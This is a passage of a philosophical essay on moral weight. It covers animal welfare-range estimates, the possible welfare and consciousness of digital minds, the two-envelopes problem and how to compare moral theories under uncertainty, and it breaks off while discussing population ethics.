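A being's *moral weight* is how much its welfare counts relative to a human's. It depends on whether the being is conscious, since most people think something without experiences has no welfare. It also depends on the being's *welfare range*, the distance between the best and worst it can feel at any one time. Someone might also think a human's suffering matters more than a chicken's even if the two suffer equally.

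People may give an animal the same moral weight for different reasons. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all give a chicken a weight of 0.1. Ana thinks chickens are certainly conscious but have a tenth of our welfare range. Ben thinks their range is as wide as ours but gives only a 10% chance that they feel anything. Carla is sure that chickens feel as much as we do but believes their suffering matters a tenth as much as a person's. A discovery about chicken brains could change Ana's mind or Ben's, but not Carla's, because her discount is a moral claim.

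### What animals can feel

The most ambitious attempt to estimate welfare ranges is a project that Rethink Priorities began in 2021, covering 11 farmed species from pigs to silkworms. The researchers assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. They also assumed that equal welfare counts equally, which rules out Carla's view. In *New Open Access Book*, which announces the book he edited about the project, Fischer grants that capacity for welfare is the same as moral weight only on controversial assumptions like these.

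Nobody can measure directly how intense a feeling is, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. They began with theories that pleasure and pain mark information as important, let an animal compare very different options, or help it learn. If so, animals that represent the world in more detail, make more complex decisions and have more emotions may also feel more intensely. The researchers searched the scientific literature for evidence of about a hundred traits that might indicate these abilities, such as parental care and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else. They combined the results in several models and ran simulations to get a range of estimates for each species.

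They then adjusted the estimates in two ways. Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where humans see a steady glow, which may mean they experience more moments per second than we do. The researchers gave this possibility some weight, which helped push certain estimates above the human level. They also reduced each estimate to reflect the chance that the species is not sentient, meaning it cannot feel pleasure or pain. The table gives some of the results, with a human at 1.

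| Species | Median | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

These figures are already discounted for doubt about sentience, so they need no further discount. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project's technical note, gives an average probability of sentience of 0.925 for pigs, 0.876 for chickens and 0.466 for bees.

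The figure for chickens compares how intensely a chicken and a person can feel at a given moment. It doesn't mean that one person is worth three chickens, because people live much longer. For example, an animal with half our welfare range that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the total capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80.

Rethink Priorities uses a reform of chicken farming to show how a welfare range affects a decision. Suppose a chicken's range is a tenth of ours. A year in a conventional cage puts a hen halfway from neutral to the worst she can feel, and a year in a cage-free barn puts her a quarter of the way there. If the good and bad halves of the range are equally wide in both species, moving her to the barn for a year is worth 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 years of healthy human life. Moving 40 hens for a year then does as much good as giving one person an extra healthy year.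 If chickens instead range from −9 to 1 while humans range from −50 to 50, a chicken's range is still a tenth of ours, but the gain per hen rises to 0.045 years.

The intervals are so wide that the medians are not very reliable. For shrimp, the interval runs from zero to more than the value for a human. This is partly because research is missing. When the researchers found no studies of a trait in a species, they treated the gap as evidence of a smaller welfare range, and they suspect this largely explains why fish score lower than chickens. They also scored most traits only as present or absent, which ignores differences such as those between how humans and hens care for their young.

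It is also unclear whether a list of abilities measures how intensely an animal feels. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, report that Fischer concedes his method may track the variety of an animal's feelings instead of their strength. They also relay an objection that the same trait need not matter equally to every species. A solitary animal probably doesn't suffer from never falling in love, and by a dog's standards, our poor sense of smell might count as a gap in our capacity for welfare.

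Estimates based on neuron counts are far lower. Dusel and Wieck list several for chickens, ranging from 0.000003 to 0.017, compared with the median of 0.332 from Rethink Priorities. The choice of method therefore changes a chicken's weight by a factor of about 20 to 100,000. Neuron counts are not obviously better, since many neurons may have functions unrelated to feeling, and even the researchers who use them admit to major shortcomings.

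Averaging over several methods doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to choose the weights. Fischer's book gives 60% to a model that adds up traits, 30% to a neurophysiological model and 10% to a model on which all species have the same range. A contributor to the online discussion *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration* complains that people guess such weights without checking what they imply. The complaint is reasonable, since a 10% weight on equal ranges guarantees an average of at least 0.1 for any creature that is certainly sentient, even one with a few hundred neurons.

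Bruns and Davies (2022), in *Moral Weights of Animals, Considering Viewpoint Uncertainty*, sampled scholars' main views on six kinds of animal, from crickets to elephants. Their 90% interval ran from no value to the value of a human. According to the web page for Fischer's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, its results are tentative and there is no accepted method for comparing welfare across species. Fischer does stand by the looser claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than ours. That seems reasonable, though it depends heavily on the project's policy of not assuming differences between species without evidence.

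### Minds that could gain more than humans

Most of the animal estimates are below the human level. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that artificial minds could far exceed it. They distinguish *super-beneficiaries*, which get superhuman amounts of well-being from a given quantity of resources, from *super-patients*, whose interests count for more than a human's equally strong interests. Super-patients are possible only if Carla is right that equal welfare can count unequally.

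Digital minds may be super-beneficiaries simply because they take few resources to create and sustain. They need no food or housing, and their owners can copy them as fast as they can build the hardware. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind that runs a thousand times faster fits a thousand years of experience into one year, but it also needs roughly a thousand times as much hardware, so the welfare per unit of computing power hardly changes. Speed matters more on person-affecting views, because it lets a mind that already exists gain far more than any human could.

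Designers might also make digital minds feel better than we do. Hunger, boredom and tolerance limit human pleasures, and software needn't have any of them. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that natural selection would have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating improves those chances nearly as much. An engineer could build a digital mind whose pleasures were as good as torture is bad.

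Other routes depend on what welfare is. If it is getting what one wants, a designer could create minds whose main wish is already satisfied, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. If that wish seems too silly to count, the designer could give them ordinary desires for love and knowledge and satisfy those in virtual reality. Making desires superhumanly strong is harder, because we can infer from a being's choices only how strong its desires are relative to one another. If we therefore gave every being's desires equal weight, a digital thermostat would count as much as a person.

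The size of a mind could matter too. If welfare grows more slowly than the cost of building a bigger mind, a given budget produces the most welfare when spent on many tiny minds, but if welfare grows faster, a few giant minds are best. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be an odd coincidence if the ideal size were exactly ours. Much of the human brain also seems to add little to how much we feel. For example, a large part of it processes fine visual detail, yet blind people are just as aware as anyone else.

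Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at least some of these nine routes would probably work, which is convincing if digital minds can have welfare. But every route depends on that premise, so the number of routes doesn't make the premise more likely. Several of them could also lead to misery as easily as to happiness.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that a being's moral status depends on its psychological capacities. If that is why humans count for more than chickens, a mind with much greater capacities would be a "super-patient" that counts for more than humans. Some philosophers reply that humans have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. Shulman and Bostrom endorse a principle of non-discrimination, under which two beings that function in the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

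### Estimating whether machines are conscious

A hedonist will care about such minds only if machines can feel. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) assesses the evidence on whether existing systems are conscious. According to *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)*, the researchers asked experts which of more than 200 relevant properties are present in each of four systems: humans, chickens, the leading language models of 2024 and ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. They then used a statistical model to calculate what the answers imply on 13 perspectives on consciousness, and combined the results according to how credible experts find each perspective.

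The evidence was against the 2024 language models being conscious, but it was not decisive, and it was much weaker than the evidence against ELIZA. The models were more likely to be conscious according to perspectives that emphasise thinking, and much less likely according to those that emphasise biology. Weighting the perspectives differently would change the overall result considerably, as *Digital Consciousness Model results and key takeaways* acknowledges.

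The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. Suppose the evidence is half as likely if a language model is conscious as if it isn't. A starting probability of one in six, which the researchers used, then falls to about 9%, while 50% falls to 33% and 1% falls to 0.5%. *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* adds that the researchers' model sets aside our certainty that humans are conscious, to keep the results for different systems comparable. Its outputs are therefore not the probabilities that a well-informed person should hold.

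The model can help show which way the evidence points under each perspective and how much of the disagreement comes from theory, but it cannot show which perspective is right. Language models are particularly difficult to assess because they can produce signs of an inner life as a result of learning from human writing. The same signs would be stronger evidence in a chicken, which cannot have learned them from text.

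Forecasts about future machines are more favourable. In *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, Bradford Saad gives about a 70% chance that an AI system could matter morally for its own sake. The typical estimate for machine consciousness in his survey with Caviola was higher, at 90%. Saad thinks that if machines can have experiences at all, some could almost certainly matter morally, so his own probability that machines can have experiences can't be much above 70% either.

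Saad argues that human experience varies with what the brain does and stays much the same despite constant small changes in cells and neurotransmitters. This suggests that experience depends on how a system functions, which a computer could copy. He adds that if consciousness needed some specific biological ingredient, it would be a remarkable coincidence that evolution produced it. These are good reasons to take machine consciousness seriously, but, as Saad acknowledges, they are not proof. All the human evidence comes from living brains, and nobody has observed the same functions running on anything else.

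Even a reliable test for consciousness would leave a machine's welfare range unknown. Rethink Priorities inferred animals' ranges from what feelings do for creatures that evolved, and an engineered mind may have acquired the same abilities in a completely different way. Someone could reasonably think a conscious program might feel as much as we do, or almost nothing. The average of these two possibilities depends on the unit used to measure welfare.

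### Two elephants and one human

Brian Tomasik sets out the problem on his website, Reducing Suffering. Two elephants and one human are about to feel a temporary pain. Someone can press a button that spares the human or a button that spares both elephants, but she can't press both. She gives credence 0.5 to the view that all animals count equally. She gives the other 0.5 to the view that they count in proportion to brain size, on which an elephant counts for a quarter of a human. (The quarter comes from an old, mistaken neuron count, but that doesn't affect the logic.)

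| | If an elephant counts as 1 human | If an elephant counts as 1/4 of a human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of sparing both elephants, with sparing the human set at 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Value of sparing the human, with sparing both elephants set at 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Sparing the elephants is 1.25 times as good as sparing the human when she calculates in human units, but sparing the human is 1.25 times as good as sparing the elephants when she calculates in elephant units. She has learned nothing new between the two calculations, and only the change of unit has altered how much is at stake on each view. Fixing the human's value at 1 puts more at stake if all animals count equally, which favours the elephants, while fixing the elephants' value at 1 puts more at stake if brain size matters, which favours the human.

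The gap grows with the uncertainty. Suppose we think a digital mind is equally likely to count as much as a human or one millionth as much. In human units, a digital mind is worth (1 + 0.000001)/2 on average, or about half a human. In digital units, a human is worth either 1 or 1,000,000 digital minds, which averages about 500,000. Helping a thousand digital minds is therefore worth about 500 times as much as helping one human in the first calculation, and about one 500th as much in the second. The two calculations disagree about whether helping one human is worth more than helping any group of between 2 and 500,000 digital minds.

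### Using human welfare as the unit

The problem takes its name from an older puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another, and a person holding one of them may swap. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half or double what she holds, which would make it worth 1.25 times as much on average. But after swapping, she could use the same reasoning to justify swapping back. Suppose the envelopes contain $10 and $20. She gains $10 by swapping if she holds the smaller sum and loses $10 if she holds the larger one, so on average she gains nothing. The mistake was to use the amount she holds as the unit, since that amount is $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

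Tomasik accepts that a fixed unit solves the problem when the doubt is purely factual. Suppose happiness depends on how fast certain neurons fire, and researchers have measured this in humans but not in elephants. A human's happiness is 1, and that of two elephants is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. Creating two happy elephants for a minute then has an expected value of 1.25, compared with 1 for a happy human. Switching from the human to the elephants gains 0.25, and switching back loses 0.25. There is no paradox because the human's value is 1 whichever figure is right for the elephants.

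Some people extend this reasoning to all doubts about what other beings feel. We know our own pain from experience, and learning how many neurons produce it, or learning more about elephants or computers, wouldn't change how much a burn hurts. This approach therefore holds human welfare fixed and treats all the uncertainty as being about the other being's welfare.

This also gives Rethink Priorities a reply to the two-envelopes problem. Its models differ on which traits indicate intense feelings, which is a factual question. They all assume that pleasure and pain are what matter and that equal amounts count equally. Rethink Priorities can therefore average their estimates in human units without mixing moral theories. The reply works as long as there is a fact about how intensely a shrimp feels. If the question of how much a shrimp suffers is partly about how we should classify its states,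 some of the uncertainty is moral.

An alien could make the same argument about us, so using human units seems to favour our own viewpoint. Suppose a human thinks an alien's pain is equally likely to be half or twice as intense as hers. In human units, the alien's pain averages 1.25 times her own. The alien, measuring in units of its own pain, concludes that hers averages 1.25 times its own. If each could rescue only one of the two, each would rescue the other. Defenders of human units reply that the two have different evidence, because each has felt only its own pain.

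That reply isn't quite enough. Someone who has forgotten what every feeling is like has no reason to favour humans over aliens. But she knows that as soon as she feels pain again, however bad it is, she will start to favour aliens. If she can predict that change whatever she feels, the feeling can't justify it.

The solution to the envelope problem also applies here. Suppose one of the two pains, human or alien, has a strength of 10 and the other 20, but she doesn't know which is which. If she finds that hers is 20, the alien's must be 10. The alien's pain can't be equally likely to be half or double hers whatever she finds, unless the possible strengths have no upper or lower limit. To use her own pain as evidence, she would need some idea of how intense pains in general could have been and where human pain falls among them. Nobody has such an idea, so human units are less secure for comparing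 intensities than their defenders suggest.

Human units are easier to defend when the main doubt is whether a being feels anything at all. If a digital mind is equally likely to feel exactly what we do or nothing, it counts on average as half a human. We can't calculate the human's average value in digital units, because if the digital mind feels nothing, we would have to divide by zero. A conscious digital mind would disagree with our figure of one half, but only because it would know from experience that it can feel, while we are unsure whether it can.

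### When the doubt is about morality

Human units are harder to defend when the doubt is like Carla's. Suppose someone knows exactly what a digital mind feels, and that it feels as much as we do. No fact about anyone's experience will settle her remaining doubt about whether its welfare counts as much as an equal amount of human welfare or only a millionth as much.

Tomasik argues that the two-envelopes problem has no solution here. Multiplying all of a theory's values by 1,000 leaves its ranking of options unchanged, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one scale to another. But the multiplication can change which option has the highest average value across theories. In the elephant case, multiplying the brain-size view's values by 1,000 gives the human a higher average, (1,000 + 1)/2 = 500.5, than the two elephants, (500 + 2)/2 = 251.

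The same happens with the digital mind. If a human is worth 1 on the equal-weight view and k on the view that a digital mind counts a millionth as much as a human, then with even credence in the two views, a digital mind's expected value is (1 + k/1,000,000)/(1 + k) times a human's.

| Value of a human on the unequal view (k) | Average worth of a digital mind |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1/2 of a human |
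| 1,000 | 1/1,000 of a human |
| 1,000,000 | About 1/500,000 of a human |

Measuring value in human units sets k, the exchange rate between the two moral theories, at 1, while measuring it in digital units sets k at a million. Neither number has any special standing, and the numbers in between are just as consistent with both theories. People who choose a unit usually don't notice that they are also choosing an exchange rate.

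One can still argue for setting k at 1. If human pain is bad for the same reason on both views, it seems natural to give it the same value on both. That fits someone who thinks a digital mind lacks part of what makes suffering matter. It fits less well if the unequal view is that humans have a special dignity that multiplies the importance of their welfare, because then human welfare should have a higher value on the unequal view and the digital mind's should have the same value on both.

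Human welfare also has more than one component. Someone may think it equally likely that a particular pain matters half as much or twice as much as a particular thwarted desire. If she fixes the value of either one at 1, the other is worth 1.25 on average. The weight she gives a machine with desires but no feelings would therefore depend heavily on which one she fixed.

Tomasik advises people not to average over moral weights when their uncertainty is moral. If someone gives even credence to a chicken counting for 2/3 or 1/10 of a human, he thinks she shouldn't settle on the average, 0.38. He suggests she instead imagine each view as a faction that bargains for a share of her resources. This advice seems too strict for theories that differ only slightly. Two hedonists who agree about ordinary pains, and about why they are bad, can compare their values even if one of them gives extra weight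 to more complex pleasures. The advice is much more persuasive when the theories give entirely different accounts of why humans matter.

The choice of unit affects which far-future population has the higher expected value in some scenarios but not others. In Newberry's estimates, a Solar System full of digital minds would hold about a thousand times as many lives as one full of biological humans. If a digital life is equally likely to count as much as a human life or a millionth as much, the digital population is worth more when value is measured in human lives, but less when it is measured in digital lives. In the Milky Way, where the ratio is a billion to one, the digital population is worth more in either unit. But if the lower possibility is a trillionth instead of a millionth, the result for the Milky Way also depends on the unit.

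## Comparing what is at stake between moral theories

Choosing a unit of welfare can mean choosing an exchange rate between moral theories, because a theory doesn't seem to determine its own scale. If someone who is certain of one theory thinks that getting outcome B for sure is exactly as good as a coin toss between outcomes A and C, then on her theory B is better than C by as much as A is better than B. Judgements like this fix the ratios between all the theory's differences in value, but they don't fix a unit for measuring those differences.

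This causes no problem until she becomes unsure of the theory and wants to average it with another. She then needs an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how large a difference in value on one theory is relative to a difference on another. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens averaging without one to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, give a small example with two possible populations.

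| | People | Average well-being | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Population B | 16 | 25 | 400 |

On the average view, the value of an outcome is the average well-being of the people in it, so A is better than B by 50 − 25 = 25. On the total view, B is better by 400 − 200 = 200. With credence 0.5 in each view, B comes out ahead by 0.5 × (25 − 50) + 0.5 × (400 − 200) = 87.5. But the average view determines only that A is better than B and how large that difference is relative to other differences in average well-being. Multiplying all of the view's values by a million would represent it equally well, and A would then come out ahead by about 12.5 million.

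B wins if we multiply the average view's original numbers by less than 8, and A wins if we multiply them by more. We can't settle the multiplier just by assuming that an extra unit of well-being for everybody is equally good on both views, because the result depends on which population we start with. In population A, the extra unit raises the average by 1 and the total by 4, so the multiplier is 4 and B wins. In population B, it raises the average by 1 and the total by 16, so the multiplier is 16 and A wins.

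### Why some philosophers reject all comparisons

James Hudson, Edward Gracely and John Broome have claimed that comparisons of this kind don't exist. They worry that nothing in either theory could determine the correct multiplier for converting one theory's values into the other's. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, separates two versions of this worry. The first is that theories may measure different things. If only happiness has value on one theory and only virtue on another, neither contains a rate for trading happiness against virtue. The second applies even to theories that measure the same thing, since each still lacks a fixed unit.

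If the sceptics are right, the expected choiceworthiness rule gives no answer whenever two theories conflict. A person would have to follow the theory she finds most plausible or rescale the theories by some statistical rule.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the argument would rule out comparisons people make all the time. If James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane thinks it is an abomination, we understand that Jane thinks it is worse than James does. A sceptic can say that we are only comparing ranks. Perhaps James puts extramarital sex between jaywalking and lying, while Jane puts it between lying and murder. They answer that ranks alone can't explain why it seems sensible to avoid eating chicken if you think it is probably fine but might be a grave wrong.

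That answer won't persuade a defender of My Favourite Theory, who doesn't think hedging is sensible. But someone who rejects all comparisons of stakes between moral theories must also deny that our duty to give to the poor is stronger if Peter Singer is right than if he is wrong. That denial is hard to believe, so at least some comparisons probably make sense.

### Matching theories where they coincide

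Singer's view and its common-sense rival differ on one question and agree on most others, which suggests a way to compare them. Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli and Christian Tarsney have all proposed finding something that has the same value on two theories and using it to put the theories' values on a common scale.

Greaves and Ord illustrate this with the total view and a person-affecting view that counts only people who exist now. The two views seem to agree about what is good for a person and to differ only over who counts, so it is natural to give a unit of well-being for a living person the same value on both. Giving that unit to each of ten future people is then ten times as good on the total view and worth nothing on the person-affecting view.

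Matching is harder when theories differ over how well-being counts. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Annie and Betty, who are both 16 and will each live another nine years if saved. Under utilitarianism, the value of a life is the number of years in it, and under one version of prioritarianism, it is the square root of that number. Under both theories, saving Betty adds exactly as much value as saving Annie. Sepielli originally took this kind of structural agreement as the sign that two theories coincide.

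Saving Annie is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If both women are instead 64, saving Annie is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. The two rates contradict each other, and Sepielli gave up the proposal.

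Tarsney's version matches kinds of reason instead. If beauty matters on two theories, we should assume it matters equally on both unless we have an explanation for why it wouldn't. This assumption can also lead to contradictions. Suppose someone takes three theories seriously. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good had the same value on every theory, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure.

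Tarsney would say that she needs a further belief about why one of these goods matters more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, because the sceptic denies that she needs any belief about how the theories compare. Tarsney's rule does fail as an answer to the sceptic, but someone who already accepts that some comparisons make sense can still use it as a default.

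Two theories with nothing in common may be comparable through a third. Abel, another of MacAskill and colleagues' characters, doesn't know whether only pleasure matters, only achievement matters, or both do. But he is sure of the rate at which to trade pleasure off against achievement if both matter, so he can use that rate to compare the first two theories. Beth shares his doubts but is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both mattered, so she has no rate to use.

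### A scale shared by all theories

Matching gives people a reason to accept a comparison, but it does not explain what would make the comparison true. MacAskill and colleagues propose that there is a single scale of choiceworthiness, independent of any theory. Baker accepts this scale for the sake of argument in the example of the trivial lie.

MacAskill and colleagues model the scale of choiceworthiness on mass. Some philosophers think that an object's mass is a property it has in itself. Others think that mass consists entirely in relations, such as one object being heavier than another. Only the first group can make sense of a universe in which everything has twice the mass it has in ours, since all the relations between objects would be the same. MacAskill and colleagues take the first view of choiceworthiness. On their view, an act would have different amounts of choiceworthiness depending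 on whether the total view or the average view is true, and we can compare these amounts just as we can compare an object's mass in the two universes.

This commits them to abstract moral properties, which many philosophers find suspicious. They reply that anyone who is unsure which moral theory is true already believes in moral facts, and that it would be odd to accept moral facts but object to moral properties. They concede that theories that assume the rival, relational view of choiceworthiness may still not be comparable with other theories.

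A more practical objection is that we have no way to measure choiceworthiness on the scale. Knowing that the total and average views have a true exchange rate therefore doesn't tell us whether it is above or below 8.

### Amplified theories

The shared scale also allows for *amplified* theories. Theory T₂ is an amplified version of T₁ if, for every option A,

CW₂(A) = k × CW₁(A) + c

where k is greater than 1 and c is any constant. The two theories rank all options in the same order, and the ratios between their differences in value are the same. But on T₂ every difference is k times as large, so everything matters k times more.

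MacAskill and colleagues explain how somebody could believe in such a theory. Suppose a woman thinks that her friends' welfare matters ten times as much as strangers' welfare, and then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might decide that friendship adds no moral value, which lowers the value of a unit of welfare for a friend from 10 to 1. Or she might decide that she should regard everybody as family, which raises the value of a unit for a stranger from 1 to 10. MacAskill and colleagues call the first view Benthamite utilitarianism and the second kinship utilitarianism. She would make exactly the same choices if she were certain of either view, but it would be fitting to feel disappointment at the first and a new sense of connection at the second.

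Once she is uncertain, her choice can depend on which of these views she finds plausible. Suppose she has credence 0.2 in one of them and 0.8 in a theory on which breaking a promise is a wrong of size 1. Suppose also that breaking a promise would give a stranger one unit of welfare. On the Benthamite view, the expected gain is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is less than the expected wrong of 0.8, so she should keep the promise. On the kinship view, the expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she should break it.

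If a theory consisted only of rankings and ratios, these two views would be the same theory in different units. On a shared scale they are distinct, as are the versions for every other value of k. Comparing the total and average views then becomes a matter of deciding how to divide one's credence among infinitely many versions of each.

Greaves and Ord call a version of a theory "hysterical" if everything matters a million times more on it, and they think it reasonable to give such theories very low credence. Their example shows how low it would have to be. Suppose someone still has credence 0.5 in the average view but divides it between the ordinary version and the hysterical one. A beats B if the hysterical version gets more than about seven millionths of that 0.5, or about seven billionths if the version is amplified a billion times.

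Credence therefore has to fall faster than amplification rises. If she gives the ordinary version half of her credence in the average view, the version with k = 2 a quarter, the version with k = 4 an eighth, and so on, every version contributes the same amount to the expected value, so the sum grows without limit. Amplified versions of the total view could balance this only if she knew how to pair the versions of the two views, which was the original problem.

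MacAskill and colleagues treat deciding what credence each version deserves as ordinary moral philosophy, which relies on intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. They also suggest that people should change their beliefs no more than the arguments require. If the woman gave up favouring her friends because equal concern is simpler, she should lean towards the Benthamite view. If she gave it up because it is arbitrary whom she befriended, she should lean towards the kinship view. Neither argument supports a view on which strangers matter a million times more than she used to think.

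This advice is sensible for someone who starts from one theory and revises part of it. It helps much less with the total and average views, since few people arrive at either by revising the other. A multiplier of 1 may seem natural for comparing these views only because philosophers usually write them as a plain sum and a plain average.

### Comparisons that depend on the person choosing

If no fact about the theories settles the exchange rate between them, perhaps the person choosing may set it. Riedener's *Uncertain Values* (2021) examines when comparisons between theories of value hold. Greaves and Ord associate his earlier work with the view that everyone must adopt some exchange rate but may choose from a wide range. Some philosophers take a similar view of credences, which they think must be consistent but may otherwise vary from person to person.

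Riedener proved that if a person's preferences under moral uncertainty meet certain consistency conditions, she acts as if she were maximising expected value at some exchange rate between the theories, which can be inferred from her preferences. For example, her multiplier is 4 if she would be indifferent between populations A and B with credence 2/3 in the average view, and 16 if she would be indifferent with credence 1/3.

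MacAskill and colleagues think that accounts like this reverse the order of explanation. Kate has credence 0.8 in common-sense views about how to spend her money and 0.2 in Singer's view. It seems that she should give some of it away because more is at stake if Singer is right. If that difference in stakes were merely a consequence of what she should do, it could not also be the reason she should do it.

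A defender can answer that the right rate is whatever Kate would reach through ideal deliberation, for instance by revising her existing beliefs as little as possible. This narrows the range of rates without requiring a scale of abstract properties. But unless only one rate remains, two people with the same evidence and the same credences can make opposite choices and both be right. That result is awkward for anyone who wanted moral guidance, even though people accept it about tastes.

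Makins drops comparisons of choiceworthiness altogether. He replaces an option's choiceworthiness on a theory with how much the agent would desire the option, all things considered, supposing the theory were true:

ED(A) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) × d(A | Tᵢ)

Here P(Tᵢ) is her credence in theory Tᵢ, and d(A | Tᵢ) is how strongly she desires option A on the supposition that Tᵢ is true. All the desires belong to one person, so they are already on one scale.

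His example is a lottery winner choosing whether to give money to a malaria charity or to her family. She has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory on which giving to the charity is worth 1,000 and giving to her family 10, and credence 0.6 in a theory of special obligations on which they are worth 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness of giving to the charity is 424, against 40 for giving to her family. But she may care about her family whatever morality requires. Suppose her desire to give to the charity would have strength 80 if the impartial theory were true and 20 if the other were, while her desire to give to her family would have strength 50 and 60 (these desire figures are invented). Giving to the charity then scores 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44, and giving to her family scores 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56.

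The method also works for moral codes that contain no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, because a person can imagine that lying is forbidden and ask how much she would then want to lie. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether a credible theory could rank options without any sense of how far apart they are. Such a theory could rank giving $4,999 to charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both, but it could not treat the second gap as larger than the first.

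The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that desires under different suppositions can't be compared, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things. Makins replies that we compare beliefs under different suppositions all the time. For example, we can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test.

More worryingly, the method permits someone to ignore strangers if she would hardly care about them even if morality required it. Makins accepts this because he is describing how to pursue one's ends rationally, and people can still criticise her ends on moral grounds. But a conscientious person wants her desires to reflect how much is at stake on each theory. She would have to compare the stakes before she knew what to desire, so Makins's method does not solve the original problem for her.

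### Theories that count digital minds and theories that don't

Suppose scientists had established that digital minds feel as much as humans do, leaving only the moral question open. A donor can provide one unit of welfare to each of 1,000 humans or to each of a million digital minds. She has credence 0.99 in a theory on which only humans count and 0.01 in a theory on which digital minds count equally.

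If the sceptics are right, she can't average the two theories at all. If she follows her favourite theory, she will help the humans.

Matching the two theories on the value of human welfare favours helping the digital minds. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar pair of theories, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures, and find it obvious that human welfare has the same value on both. On that assumption, helping the humans is worth 1,000 on either theory, while helping the digital minds has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Helping the digital minds has the higher expected value as long as her credence that they count is above 0.1%.

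A shared scale allows this comparison and many others. MacAskill and colleagues describe Thomas, who thinks human welfare matters ten times as much as animal welfare because humans are rational, then comes to see the two as equal. He may have decided that rationality adds nothing, in which case human welfare matters less than he thought, or that animals are rational too, in which case animal welfare matters more. The donor's two theories could be related in either way. If her humans-only theory is that humans have a special dignity, human welfare should have a higher value on that theory than on her other one, and helping the humans is the better choice once that value is more than about ten times as high.

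On the view that Greaves and Ord associate with Riedener, the donor might be free to settle on equal values or on a ratio of twenty to one, and so to help either group. For Makins's account, suppose she would want to help the thousand humans just as much whichever theory were true, and would not want to help the million digital minds if they didn't count. She should then help the digital minds only if her desire to help all million of them, if they did count, would be more than a hundred times as strong as her desire to help the humans. Few people's concern grows in proportion to the number of beings they can help, so most donors in her position would probably choose the humans.

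## How a moral theory given little credence can decide the answer

If the donor sets her two theories to give human welfare the same value, she should help the million digital minds, even though she is 99% sure that they don't count. Greaves and Ord use the term *overpowering* for cases like this, where a theory with low credence decides the result because its stakes are much higher than those of its rivals.

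As an extreme case, suppose someone has credence 0.999 in a theory on which every option is equally good, and splits the remaining 0.001 equally between two other theories. She will rank her options exactly as if she had credence 0.5 in each of those two, because the first theory adds the same amount to every option's expected value. Person-affecting views come close to being such a theory when the question is whether to add happy people, because they give no reason against adding them, as MacAskill and colleagues point out.

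Overpowering is systematic in choices that affect how many people will ever live. For any credence in the total view above zero, the expected choiceworthiness rule leads to the same choice as the total view if the possible population is large enough. There are some exceptions that matter a great deal for digital minds.

### What each view measures

The differences between the views are easiest to see in their value functions, the formulas that give the value of an outcome. In the table, n is the number of people who ever live and w is their average lifetime well-being.

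| View | Value of an outcome | Does the value of adding happy people have a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Total | w × n | No |
| Average | w | Yes |
| Variable value, first version | w × g(n) | Yes |
| Variable value, second version | f(w) × g(n) | Yes |
| Person-affecting, present people only | w × n, for past and present people | Yes, it is zero |
| Person-affecting, necessary people only | w × n, for people who exist whatever we choose | Yes, it is zero |
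| Critical level | (w − α) × n | No, if their well-being is above α |

On variable value views, extra people have diminishing value. The function g rises with the number of people but never passes a ceiling, and f rises more and more slowly with average well-being. For example, g(n) might be 10¹⁰ × n/(n + 10¹⁰), which has a ceiling of 10 billion. If average well-being is 1, a population of 10 billion is worth 5 billion and a population of 100 billion is worth about 9.1 billion. Any number of further people at the same level would add at most about 0.9 billion.

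On critical-level views, a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above some level α. The total view is the special case where α is zero.

### Why the total view's stakes keep growing

Suppose the present generation can do something that raises its own well-being by a total of s but adds a probability p of imminent extinction. If humanity survives, N more people will live, with average well-being w.

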